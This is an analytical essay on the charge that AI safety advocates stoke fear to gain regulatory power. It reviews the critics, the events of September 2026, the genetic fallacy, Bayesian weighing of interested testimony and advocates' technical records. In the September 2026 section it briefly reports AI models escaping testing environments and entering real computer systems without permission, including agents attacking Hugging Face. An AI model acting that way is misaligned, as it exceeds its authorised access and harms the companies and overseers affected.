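# The accusation that AI safety advocates use fear to gain control over a technology they cannot build

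## What the accusation says and whom it targets

AI safety advocates are people and groups who warn that advanced artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe and who call for precautions. Some fear human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future, which the field calls existential risks. Others worry more about a crippling cyberattack or an engineered disease. Since 2023, critics including investors, US officials, journalists and university scholars have accused advocates of seeking power. The full accusation is that advocates frighten voters and politicians to gain control, through regulation, over a technology they cannot build themselves. Few critics make every part of this accusation, and they often have different advocates in mind.

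### The advocates and their demands

Ben Landau-Taylor (2025), in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, is hostile to the movement but summarises its warning fairly. In his summary, more intelligent beings outcompete less intelligent ones, as humans outcompeted the mastodons, and developers are on course to make computers that think as broadly and creatively as the smartest people. A superintelligence, a system far beyond human ability, would pursue whatever goals its makers had managed to give it. If those goals did not match human values, it would eliminate humanity while remaking the world to suit its goals. Misalignment is the field's term for an AI system pursuing aims that its developers or users did not intend.

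Heads of AI companies warn about deliberate misuse as well as misalignment. Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, and his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) lists cyberattacks, bioterrorism and serious economic disruption as risks alongside the loss of control over AI.

The milder demands would require developers to assess the risks of a new model and let outsiders test it. The stricter ones come mostly from campaigners. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking developers to stop training their strongest models for six months, and asking governments to impose a moratorium if developers refused. The Dossier's *AI Doomers Agree on One Thing*, a hostile opinion piece, lists two later proposals. ControlAI, a campaign group, wants a British law against superintelligent AI. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute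 (MIRI) proposes an international agreement that would gather AI chips into declared facilities, monitor their use and restrict some kinds of research.

These organisations are independent advocates that neither work for an AI developer nor own one. The oldest is MIRI, whose founder Eliezer Yudkowsky and president Nate Soares wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Others include the Center for AI Safety, led by Dan Hendrycks, and PauseAI, which holds street protests. Few people join such protests. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* estimated that between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people protested outside Anthropic's San Francisco office in March 2026.

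University scientists give the warnings much of their credibility. Schneier on Security's *AI Risks* (2023) places Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the "Godfathers of AI", in the safety camp. Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his part in developing AI, left Google in 2023 to speak more freely about the technology's dangers. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who devoted his 2021 BBC Reith Lectures to AI, also lends the warnings credibility.

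In July 2026, 1,171 employees of companies that build frontier AI, the most capable models at a given time, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately slow automated AI research. The signatories included Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of OpenAI, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic.

Effective altruism is a movement whose members try to use evidence and calculation to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. It has followers in both the independent groups and the companies. Its main funder, Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025), has paid for a large share of the independent work on AI risk.

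### The charge from 2023 to 2025

Later versions of the accusation followed an essay that Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, published on the firm's site, a16z, in June 2023. He borrowed an analogy from the economist Bruce Yandle. Under Prohibition, Baptists supported the ban on alcohol because they thought drinking was wicked, and bootleggers supported it because it put their legal competitors out of business. Andreessen saw the same two kinds of supporters, the sincere and the self-interested, behind the calls for AI rules. He expected the bootleggers to win again and gain "regulatory capture, insulation from competition, the formation of a cartel". Regulatory capture happens when an industry shapes its own regulation to serve itself at the public's expense.

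Andreessen's accusation covers nearly all AI safety advocates. He says people who build or fund AI while warning about it are boasting, since confessing guilt for a terrible invention is also a way to claim credit for it. He says professional safety experts and risk researchers are "paid to be doomers" (critics use "doomer" for anyone who expects an AI catastrophe). He also sees a cult with wealthy donors behind both groups. These charges are hard to reconcile, because a frenzied believer is not cynically selling panic, though Andreessen does allow that some of his Baptists are sincere and merely give cover to others. He is most suspicious of independent advocates and academics, who draw salaries from think tanks, universities and activist groups.

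In an essay published by Palladium Magazine on 31 January 2025, Landau-Taylor writes mostly about AI safety advocates' careers and little about their sincerity. He names the Center for AI Safety, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Palisade Research and PauseAI, among others, as the lobbyists and activists of a single coalition. He writes that its members "have done very well at taking power", with key positions in the American and British governments and growing influence over state legislation. He also thinks their plan needs this power, since they expect society to handle AI better in a few years partly because they will have more influence by then. He complains that they are organised and wrong. He expects that a government that came to believe AI was the key to humanity's future would develop it for military purposes, not regulate it to a halt.

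In October 2025 David Sacks, a Silicon Valley investor who was then President Trump's "AI czar", directed the accusation at one company, writing on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) reports that Sacks was replying to a post by Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, and that he blamed the company for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting start-ups. His post is the most concise version of the accusation, naming a method (fear-mongering), a goal (regulatory capture) and a beneficiary (Anthropic). But it applies only to a firm with products to protect, and the independent safety groups have none.

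### September 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed during the summer that their models had broken out of testing environments and got into real computer systems without permission. The worst case was in July, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers.

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he was resigning from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, the last four months at Anthropic, and he accused both of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". According to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Coxon anticipated the accusation, writing that his alarm was no "marketing stunt", and he told the news site Axios that he had left before any of his equity vested.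 In the same interview, which Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* summarises, he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat a competitor. So his testimony concerned what people inside the companies believe and what he feared the race would make them do, rather than a particular act of misconduct.

Evan Hubinger, another Anthropic researcher, backed him and put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity within a decade above 10 per cent. On 9 September Hinton told the BBC's Newsnight that the estimate was "not unreasonable". An essayist in Prospect later cited the exchange as an example of credulous interviewing. Also on 9 September, Senator Bernie Sanders said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence.

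Amodei published his essay on Saturday 12 September, calling on companies and governments to slow the rate at which AI models improve. His rivals agreed within hours. Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes the Grok models, wrote, "Dario is right." TheWrap's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development* quotes Sam Altman of OpenAI, who promised to match Amodei's offer to let independent evaluators work inside the company. Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei’s call to slow frontier development* reported that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought the essay pointed "towards the right path forward", though he said the details still needed work. Satya Nadella of Microsoft also indicated agreement.

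Adam Kinzinger, a former Republican congressman, takes the danger seriously but finds the timing suspicious. His *AI Could Be Dangerous* describes a "convenient sequence of events" in which public fear came first and the industry's preferred rules followed at once. The sequence was somewhat less sudden than it looked, since more than a thousand employees had signed their statement in July and Altman said that pacing had been a main topic of discussion at OpenAI for weeks. Aditya Sinha, a policy specialist writing in The New Indian Express, has a better reason for doubt. None of the weekend's endorsements named a rate of progress, so the endorsers gave up nothing by making them. Sinha also says that Musk was one of three company heads who telephoned the president in August to stop a proposed self-regulatory body for the industry, arguing that it would entrench the three leading labs.

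The rejections began on Sunday 13 September, when Trump told reporters at his golf resort in Ireland that "negative forces" were raising dangers that would not happen. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said that an emergency rush to regulate would lose the race with China. Sacks, by then co-chair of the president's council of science advisers, told the company heads to "go ahead" and slow down if their unreleased models scared them, and to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". He added that their motive was not purely altruistic, because they faced enormous product liability if their models enabled a damaging cyberattack, as WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026) reported. This is an odd criticism, because a company has reason to fear such lawsuits only if such an attack is a real possibility.

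On Monday Trump went further and posted that AI "destroying Humanity" was a "HOAX". ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) also reports that he asked the company heads when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". Sacks, meanwhile, was saying that Amodei's plan smacked of regulatory capture, according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. The president and his adviser were making opposite objections, because rules that bankrupt the leading firms can't help those firms lock out competitors.

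The same day, Vice President JD Vance said he felt "a little bit weird" about companies begging the government to regulate them, and compared it to "a bit of a Trojan horse". IANS's *Vance questions AI firms’ push for regulation* notes that he named no company and did not explain what any of them hoped to gain. On the All-In podcast, in remarks published on 16 September, he said more bluntly, "If you're building Frankenstein, stop." But The Tribune's *Don’t build “Frankenstein” and then ask for government regulation* also records him saying that everyone he knows considers Amodei earnest, and that Amodei's position is "not about regulatory capture". Within two days, Vance had stopped questioning motives, at least Amodei's. He still objected to global governance of AI, and complained that Anthropic was refusing other companies the tools to defend themselves against its own models' hacking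 abilities.

The quarrel also spread among the advocates themselves. In November, in the week of Anthropic's stock market debut, Soares, Hendrycks, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute and the leaders of ControlAI signed a "MisAnthropic Statement" condemning the company's "reckless attempt to amass power in the name of the greater good". The Dossier quotes this line and accuses the signatories of attempting a power grab of their own. A few days later, after Amodei had published a second essay with proposals for legislation, HotAir's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) extended the charge to organisations around the company. It claims that the outside auditors Amodei wants would come from a circle of organisations that Anthropic, its investors and the founders' families and friends already control.

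### The claim that they cannot build

Critics imply that AI safety advocates cannot build AI more often than they state it, and mostly when they write about independent advocates. Techdirt's *The AI Doomers’ Playbook* comes close to stating it. It describes the worst offenders as people such as Yudkowsky, for whom AI panic is "their product, their main career, and their source of income", and says that Altman at least uses apocalyptic talk to sell actual software. A piece in The Dossier says that most "AI Doomers" want to "capture and control the technology for their peer networks", which suggests that the technology belongs to somebody else. But its author also counts Anthropic, which builds AI models, among them, and considers most of the people he attacks sincere.

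Several critics say that some advocates do build AI or have helped others build it. Andreessen concedes that some of the people he calls true believers are "actual innovators of the technology". Landau-Taylor blames the movement for helping to create the leading AI companies. Early backers of DeepMind were donors to Yudkowsky's institute, Open Philanthropy directed $30 million to OpenAI in 2017, and Anthropic's founders cited the movement's own ideas when they left OpenAI to start a rival. An essay in Salon (2024) asks, if the advocates think the race is so dangerous, why "are they participating in it?" Vance's line about Frankenstein makes sense only if its targets build AI.

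The full accusation therefore combines claims that fit different groups. Most campaign groups plausibly cannot build the technology. Anthropic and OpenAI could plausibly profit from regulation, but they build the most capable models in the world. A critic who makes both claims about the same target has to name that target, and none of those quoted here does.

### What the critics want

Andreessen, Sacks, Vance and Trump want few new restrictions on AI development, and the politicians among them give competition with China as the main reason. Trump said, "Whoever wins AI, wins." Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia designs the chips that run most AI, sides with them. Trump phoned during an interview with Huang on 14 September, and the two agreed on speakerphone that there was too much alarm.

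Advocates of open-source development have a narrower worry. They defend open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Requiring audits or a licence before release may end a small project that can't bear the expense as a large company can, and nobody can supervise every copy of a model once its parameters are public. Kantrowitz (2023), in *AI Doomers Are Finally Getting Some Long Overdue Blowback*, accepts that the people who warn of extinction may have reached their view in good faith, but argues that others exploit their fear, to the benefit of big technology firms and the detriment of open-source work. This version of the accusation doesn't depend on safety advocates having bad motives.

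The scholars also want more regulation, but of different things. Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London, warns in Prospect that rules built around "a future fantasy" distract from "the hard work of governing the technology in front of us". He and the linguist Emily Bender of the University of Washington think that talk of extinction serves the industry by advertising the power of its products and drawing attention away from existing harms, such as intellectual property theft and job displacement. They also reverse the complaint that safety advocates cannot build the technology. Bender objects that journalists treat industry insiders as the experts and leave the industry's critics in a "sceptics box", when countering the companies' power calls for many kinds of expertise. She thinks the problem with the warnings of September 2026 was that the public believed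 them because they came from people who build AI.

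## The argument in premises, and what a motive can prove

Written out in steps, the full accusation starts from four premises:

1. AI safety advocates cannot build AI.
2. They seek influence over it through regulation.
3. They gain from that influence.
4. They raise more fear than the evidence warrants.

The critic concludes that the warnings are a means to power, and therefore that people should discount them. This last step is an argument from motive, because the reason given for discounting a claim is that the speaker gains if others believe it.

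Critics rarely spell the argument out like this. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, did the same for three other popular objections to talk of extinction, and they made clear that they were reconstructing a line of thought rather than quoting anyone in particular. (Risto Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, one of the groups under attack, so he has a stake in the answer.)

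The premises about building, influence and gain can be true of an honest campaigner as well as a schemer. Suppose residents report a leak at the chemical plant next door and want stricter inspections. They could not build a chemical plant, they want a say in how this one runs, and they would gain cleaner air and perhaps higher house prices if they got it. None of this shows that they invented the leak. Advocates also differ a good deal in what they stand to gain. Swoboda and colleagues note that the signatories of the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction included academics, politicians and philanthropists who do not share the interests of technology executives.

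The argument depends mostly on the claim that advocates raise more fear than the evidence warrants. A critic can establish that only by examining the evidence about AI. If that evidence shows exaggeration, people already have a reason to discount the warnings, and the motive only explains how the exaggeration came about. Without such a finding, the advocates' desire for influence doesn't show that they are wrong about anything.

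### From a bad motive to a false warning

Suppose the critic is right that the warnings are a means to power. That motive would justify discounting the warnings in the sense of giving the speaker's word less weight, but not in the sense of treating the danger as unreal.

Philosophers call the mistake of judging a belief merely by where it came from the genetic fallacy. The American Philosophical Association blog post *Why the genetic fallacy is not a fallacy* (2021) gives the example of someone who objects to smoking bans because Nazi Germany had them. The objection fails because the evidence that smoking is harmful does not depend on what the Nazis thought. A closely related argument, the circumstantial ad hominem, alleges that self-interest rather than good evidence supports the arguer's position. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* illustrates it with factory owners whose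 own studies show that their pollution is within the law. The owners would like that to be true, but the studies may still be sound.

Klement (2002), in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, argues that a critic can infer that a belief is false from its origin only if the source is "anti-reliable", meaning that it produces false beliefs much more often than true ones. Most bad ways of forming beliefs, such as wishful thinking or consulting a magic eight-ball, are haphazard. Tracing a belief to one of them shows that the believer has no good grounds for it, but the belief may still be true, since even an eight-ball gives the right answer half the time. To show that AI safety advocates' warnings are false in this way, a critic would have to show that people who want power warn mainly about dangers that do not exist. This seems unlikely, because a real danger serves an ambitious person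 at least as well as an imaginary one.

The same reasoning applies to admirable motives. Klement imagines a politician who takes a position on gun control only because she learns from a study that she will lose the election otherwise, and then a case where the position loses her donations instead. We might admire her courage in the second case, but it doesn't make her right. Coxon's decision to leave Anthropic before his equity vested is good evidence that he was sincere, but much weaker evidence that AI will kill anyone.

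A rival account of motives can properly defeat one argument for the danger. Defenders of the warnings often say that so many eminent scientists would not be frightened unless there were something to fear. This argument infers that a belief is true from the best explanation of why people hold it, so a critic who offers a better explanation, such as salaries, status or pressure to conform, has answered it without committing a fallacy. Klement allows such replies even when they closely resemble textbook cases of the genetic fallacy. But the reply does not affect any other arguments for the danger.

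Some safety advocates accept that a belief's origins matter. In *The Genetic Fallacy*, Yudkowsky writes that it seems strange at first sight to call this a fallacy, because a belief's causes determine how reliable it is. We trust a chess computer's move because we know how the program searches, even though we can't check the search ourselves. According to Fallacy Files' *Genetic Fallacy*, the origin of a premise can matter to whether we should accept it, but the origin of an argument's reasoning is irrelevant to whether it holds. When Amodei describes what an unreleased model did inside Anthropic, outsiders have to take his word for it, so it is fair to consider his interests. They can check his reasoning for themselves if he argues from published results that a certain kind of training is dangerous.

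Readers do not reliably judge the evidence for a claim separately from the person making it. Barnes, Johnston and colleagues (2018), in *The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims*, showed scientific claims to 439 college students and, in a second experiment, to 199 adults. They paired each claim with an attack on its evidence, an attack on the scientist who made it, or both. The personal attacks seemed to do as much damage as the attacks on the evidence. A critic who wants to discredit a warning therefore has little practical need to refute it.

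### Lying, motivated belief and structural power-seeking

The phrase "a means to power" covers several accusations, which need different evidence. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then Meta's chief AI scientist, came close to separating two of them when he explained why Amodei builds a technology he fears. According to The Decoder, LeCun thought Amodei was either "intellectually dishonest and/or morally corrupt" or had a "huge superiority complex" and was deluded. The first explanation implies that Amodei does not believe what he says, and the second that he believes it for bad reasons. LeCun left out the possibility that Amodei expects others to build the technology whatever he does and thinks he would be more careful than they would.

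To show that an advocate is lying, a critic needs evidence of what the advocate privately believes, such as internal messages or accounts from colleagues who heard something different in private. Andreessen's essay offers none. A resigning employee is well placed to expose a pretence, but Coxon accused Anthropic of recklessness, not of inventing the danger. Fortune (2025) links Jensen Huang to the charge that Amodei wants to control the industry because he thinks only he can build AI safely, and reports that Amodei called this an "outrageous lie". His denial is very weak evidence, since he would presumably have said the same if the charge were true.

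Sincere but motivated belief is harder to detect, because the person who holds it has nothing to hide. The evidence usually comes from patterns across many people. *Experts* (Goldman 2001) cites a comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs. Of the studies sponsored by non-profit organisations, 38 per cent reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5 per cent of those sponsored by drug companies. That gap could exist even if few of the researchers lied. It also doesn't prove that the companies' studies were wrong, since companies might mostly pay for studies of drugs they already expect to do well.

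A similar test for AI would compare people who have the same knowledge but different stakes, or follow the same people as their stakes change. Hinton is a single case, but his reason for leaving Google suggests that his job there had restrained his warnings. Independent advocates have stakes too. Someone who has spent ten years on AI risk, and whose friends all work on it, would find it painful to conclude that it was a false alarm. Expertise doesn't offer much protection against bias either. Mizrahi's *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias* cites evidence that experts are vulnerable to much the same cognitive biases as novices.

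In *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies*, Richard Ngo (2024), who was working at OpenAI at the time, describes a pattern that requires no bad motive. He calls the AI safety community "structurally power-seeking", meaning that it tends to act in ways that significantly increase its power. He gives examples that an outsider can observe. The community raises a lot of money, seeks influence in governments and companies, and tries to control how developers shape the values of AI systems. It favors people who already worry about AI risk for jobs and grants, recruits students, and tries to keep some research and model weights from release. Ngo says that nobody gets anything done without some of this, and that big companies do it too. But he thinks the safety community does it more than most advocacy groups, partly because its members feel unusual urgency and judge actions by their consequences,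 which makes gaining power an obvious strategy.

Landau-Taylor's complaint about advocates in key government positions is also structural. This version of the accusation is the easiest to prove, since budgets, appointments and lobbying leave records, but proving it reveals the least about whether the warnings are true. Ngo still thinks outsiders have good reason to be wary. They can't easily verify stated motives, and sincere and selfish people often do the same things, so people judge a policy by its effect on the balance of power even when the arguments for it are good. This is a reason to be cautious about handing over power, but not to disbelieve the danger, so a voter could consistently accept the warning and reject the proposed regulator.

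### When a layperson has to rely on testimony

If everyone could assess the technical arguments, motives would hardly matter. Most people cannot, and they have to decide whom to believe. Goldman asks how a novice can reasonably choose between two experts who contradict each other, and lists five kinds of evidence:

- the arguments each expert gives, including replies to the other;
- whether further experts agree;
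- what others who can judge expertise think of them, including formal credentials;
- their interests and biases;
- their track records.

He holds that a novice is justified in trusting one expert more than a rival if the novice has excellent evidence that the rival is biased, no such evidence about the first expert, and no other basis for preferring either. He adds that interests are often among the easier things for a novice to find out. LeCun gave advice of this sort in May 2026, after company heads had predicted mass job losses. Angelo (2026), in *An AI ‘godfather’ says CEOs hyping job loss are ‘extremely destructive’*, quotes him as saying, "Don't listen to CEOs," because they have a vested interest in making their products seem powerful. He told people to listen to economists instead. This is a reasonable use of motive, since he directs listeners to people who know the subject and have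 less to sell.

Goldman's rule has strict conditions, though. He notes that both experts often have compromising interests, and a novice can then use those interests to choose between them only if they differ noticeably. He also worries about bias across a whole field. Researchers who depend on the same pool of money might habitually exaggerate how much their evidence shows, and a novice who asks a second researcher in the field would hear the same exaggeration. This is a more serious worry about AI safety research than Andreessen's remark that its practitioners are "paid to be doomers", because it does not require any of them to be cynical. It applies equally to research that AI companies pay for.

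Counting the experts who agree doesn't solve the problem, because their opinions may not be independent. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes, so that a thousand followers add no evidence to the guru's own word. He then shows that even less slavish followers may add nothing. A second expert's agreement adds evidence only if he is more likely to agree with the first when the claim is true than when it is false. If he would agree 80 per cent of the time either way, his agreement is worthless as evidence. The 1,171 employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* work for a handful of companies and read much of the same research, so their signatures amount to far fewer than 1,171 separate opinions. Goldman treats critical agreement as partly independent, so the signatures still add some evidence if some signers looked for flaws in the case and found none. Officials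 and investors who repeat one another's phrases about regulatory capture need the same scrutiny.

Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence. Ordinary people cannot calculate a solar eclipse a century ahead, but on the day anyone can look up and see whether the astronomer was right. Forecasts of human extinction are poorly suited to this test because nobody would be alive to check a correct one, but forecasts of smaller, earlier events suit it better. In 2023 a layperson could not have judged whether AI models would break out of their testing environments, but by the summer of 2026 such a breakout had been in the news.

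His remarks on debate are a problem for anyone who relies on motives alone. A novice who can't follow the evidence can still notice that one expert answers every point while the other doesn't, and may cautiously take this as a sign of greater expertise. A critic who responds to an argument by asking who paid for it hasn't answered it.

### An illustration with numbers

Some theorists of argument hold that a fallacious personal attack should not change anyone's belief in the conclusion. *Discounting testimony with the argument ad hominem* reports an experiment on degrees of belief with results that this view cannot explain. In *Argument Content and Argument Source*, Hahn, Harris and Corner instead treat the speaker's reliability as a matter of probability, using Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in light of new evidence.

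The following numbers are invented and serve only as an illustration. A listener starts by putting the probability of grave risk from AI at 10 per cent. If the risk is real, an informed speaker warns of it with probability 0.9. If it isn't, a disinterested speaker still warns with probability 0.1, through honest error, and a speaker who gains from alarm warns with probability 0.6. Calling this rate of false alarms *f*, the probability of grave risk after a warning is:

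(0.1 × 0.9) ÷ (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × *f*)

For the disinterested speaker this is 0.09 ÷ 0.18, or 50 per cent. For the interested speaker it is 0.09 ÷ 0.63, or about 14 per cent. The motive removes most of the warning's force, so the critics are right to ask about it. But the warning still raises the listener's estimate of the danger slightly, from 10 per cent to about 14. If *f* rises to 0.9, so that the speaker warns just as often whether or not the danger exists, the warning is not evidence either way and the listener stays at 10 per cent. A warning could count as evidence of safety only if the speaker warned *more* often when there was no danger, as Klement's anti-reliable source does.

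Lying and motivated belief both raise *f*, but structural power-seeking doesn't necessarily do so, because a group can lobby hard and hire its friends while its members report their findings honestly. The calculation applies only to a warning given without evidence. If the speaker publishes an experiment that a hostile laboratory can repeat, the listener can rely on the result, and *f* matters much less.

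### The same test for the critics

A critic's reassurance can be weighed in the same way as an advocate's warning. Suppose a disinterested critic would say there is nothing to fear with probability 0.9 if the risk is unreal and 0.1 if it is real. Hearing this lowers the listener's probability that the risk is real from 10 per cent to about 1 per cent. A critic who profits from light regulation might say the same thing with probability 0.9 if the risk is unreal and 0.6 if it is real, which lowers the listener's probability only to about 7 per cent. If the listener hears both the interested advocate and the interested critic, and neither is copying or reacting to the other, the two statements cancel exactly and the probability returns to 10 per cent.

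Andreessen ends his a16z essay by saying that he and his firm are "thrilled to back" as many AI engineers as they can. Huang sells AI chips, and LeCun was working for a competitor of Anthropic when he called Amodei dishonest or deluded. These interests don't make them wrong, just as a salary from a think tank doesn't make an advocate wrong.

Andreessen accepts the general point. He divides the advocates into Baptists and bootleggers, but writes that it "isn't sufficient to simply identify the actors and impugn their motives", and that both groups' arguments should be considered on their merits. He allows that the Baptists are sometimes right. He then argues that AI is mathematics and code, that it has no goals because it is not alive, and that those who predict it will kill people have not said what would prove them wrong. He returns to their motives only after calling their position unscientific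 and extreme. He says he would not normally do this, and concludes that the statements of paid experts "should be processed appropriately". If that means giving their unsupported word less weight, the example above supports him, but their arguments still have to be answered.

Those arguments concern matters that don't depend on anyone's motives. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to extract the reasoning of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast, including 209 conclusions about existential risk, 106 pessimistic and 87 optimistic. It makes no claims about why the guests argued as they did, and their stated reasons may differ from their private ones. On existential risk, the optimists and pessimists disagreed mainly about forecasts and about what causes what, and seldom about present facts. LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks nobody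 can control a superintelligence indefinitely, both regard human extinction as unacceptable and agree about what current systems can do, but they disagree about how fast AI will become more capable and whether people could recover from a failure.

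## Can safety advocates build AI, and does it matter?

People who do not build AI may lack the skill to train a large model, may have the skill but lack the money and computing power, or may have all three and refuse. Only a lack of skill is a reason to doubt how well they understand the technology.

### What a frontier model costs

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry's growth, estimates that xAI spent about $490 million training its Grok 4 model. One of its two methods multiplies 246 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips by a rental price of about $2 an hour. The number of hours is based largely on vague public statements by xAI, so the true cost could be quite different. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* uses Epoch's data up to July 2026 to show that the cost of the most expensive training run has grown roughly tenfold since GPT-4 in 2023.

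The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the cost of developing a leading model in the hundreds of millions of dollars. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026) gives a higher figure for 2026, roughly $1.5 billion for one run, but that figure comes from a scenario model, not from any company's accounts.

Denain and Wu point out that companies also pay for experiments, artificial training data and models they never release before they pay for the final training run. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* uses the filing to estimate that Anthropic spent at least $5.93 billion on computing for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026.

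No campaign group or university department has that kind of money. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) cites a 2024 survey in which a typical academic AI researcher could use about four graphics processors at a time, and 85 per cent of respondents had no budget for renting more. If all four were H100s, they would take about 7,000 years to do the computing that went into Grok 4. Epoch AI found no notable model from a university in 2024, and according to United Nations University, industry produced more than 90 per cent of the notable models of 2025.

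If "cannot build" means "cannot afford to build", the premise is true of the independent advocates. It is also true of nearly every computer science professor, whatever they think of the danger, and of the politicians and journalists who make the accusation.

### The technical records of leading advocates

Some of the people warning about AI invented methods that AI companies use. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Yann LeCun for their work on deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks. In 1986 Hinton, David Rumelhart and Ronald Williams popularised backpropagation, which works out how much each connection in a network contributed to an error and adjusts it accordingly. Developers still use it to train language models. In 2003 Bengio and his colleagues published a neural network that predicted the next word of a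 text, and in 2014 his group introduced attention, which today's language models rely on to weigh which parts of their input matter most at each step.

Safety researchers also helped to create reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI later used to turn a language model into ChatGPT. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, wanted to train a system on tasks for which nobody could write down a good definition of success. Their method repeats three steps:

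1. The system acts, and a person watches two clips of its behaviour, each a second or two long, and picks the better one.
2. A second network, the reward predictor, learns from these choices to score behaviour.
3. The system practises to raise its score, which produces new behaviour for the person to compare.

The predictor turns scores into a forecast of what the person will choose. If the two clips have total scores *r*₁ and *r*₂, the probability that the person prefers the first is:

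e^(*r*₁) ÷ (e^(*r*₁) + e^(*r*₂))

When the first clip scores one point higher than the second, the predicted chance that a person will prefer it is about 73 per cent. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the choices people made. With about an hour of human feedback, the researchers got a simulated robot to do a backflip.

The six researchers did the work partly because they were concerned about misalignment. A designer who cannot specify a goal exactly will write down a simpler one, and the system may achieve that goal without doing what the designer wanted. Three of the researchers worked at OpenAI, including Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, and three at DeepMind, including its co-founder Shane Legg. Christiano had a doctorate in learning theory, the mathematical study of how machines learn, and later ran OpenAI's language model alignment team, according to Filan (2021),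 who interviewed him after he left to do independent research.

Future founders of Anthropic also did much of the work on scaling laws, which helped to persuade companies to build ever larger models. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained language models with anything from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. They measured each model's loss, which is lower the better the model predicts text. When neither data nor computing power was the limit, the loss *L* of a model with *N* parameters followed a simple rule:

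*L* = (*N*c ÷ *N*)^0.076

*N*c is a constant that depends on how the text is prepared. Under this rule, doubling the number of parameters cuts the loss by about 5 per cent. Similar rules held for data and computing power, so a company could predict how much better a bigger model would be before paying for it. Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish led the research, Tom Brown helped write the training software, and Amodei guided the project. All four co-founded Anthropic.

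Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei* reports that some people see Amodei as the visionary who pioneered GPT-3, the forerunner of ChatGPT, while others see him as a control-oriented "doomer".

Some independent advocates have technical records too. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety co-invented GELU, a mathematical function that GPT-3 and many other language models use. Stuart Russell co-wrote the standard university textbook on AI. Neither has run a company's frontier training programme, but both clearly know how AI works.

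### The companies that safety advocates helped to found

Fear of AI had a part in the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Scott Alexander, who is sympathetic to the safety movement, writes on his blog Astral Codex Ten that safety advocates started the best AI companies for safety reasons. Shane Legg had written his doctoral thesis on superintelligence before he co-founded DeepMind. His co-founder Demis Hassabis has said that as superintelligence came closer, it might be best to pause and analyse the systems in minute detail. Sam Altman called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" ten months before he started OpenAI, according to a later Astral Codex Ten post. Anthropic wrote in *Core views on AI safety* (2023) that its founders thought AI might matter as much as the industrial revolution and were not confident that it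 would go well.

Landau-Taylor uses this history to argue almost the opposite of the usual accusation: that safety advocates have done more than anyone to speed up the technology they fear. He says Peter Thiel, DeepMind's first investor, met its founder at an event held by the organisation that became MIRI. Elon Musk and Ilya Sutskever signed an open letter on AI safety at a Future of Life Institute conference, and months later they were among OpenAI's co-founders. From 2015, effective altruists also invited the heads of AI companies to speak and recruit at their conferences.

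He adds that people in the movement foresaw this. In 2013 he asked two of its leaders, one of them the head of MIRI, whether their warnings might inspire people to build what they were warning about. Both told him this was entirely plausible, and neither argued that the benefits would outweigh the risk.

Some safety researchers similarly complain that RLHF made ChatGPT useful enough to set off a commercial race, though Christiano still defends having worked on it.

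This evidence shows that advocates gave the early companies money, staff and a sense of mission, but not how much later the same technology would have arrived without them. By the time Musk and Altman founded OpenAI, deep learning had produced striking results in image recognition, and Google had bought DeepMind. Other companies had strong commercial reasons to keep developing the technology.

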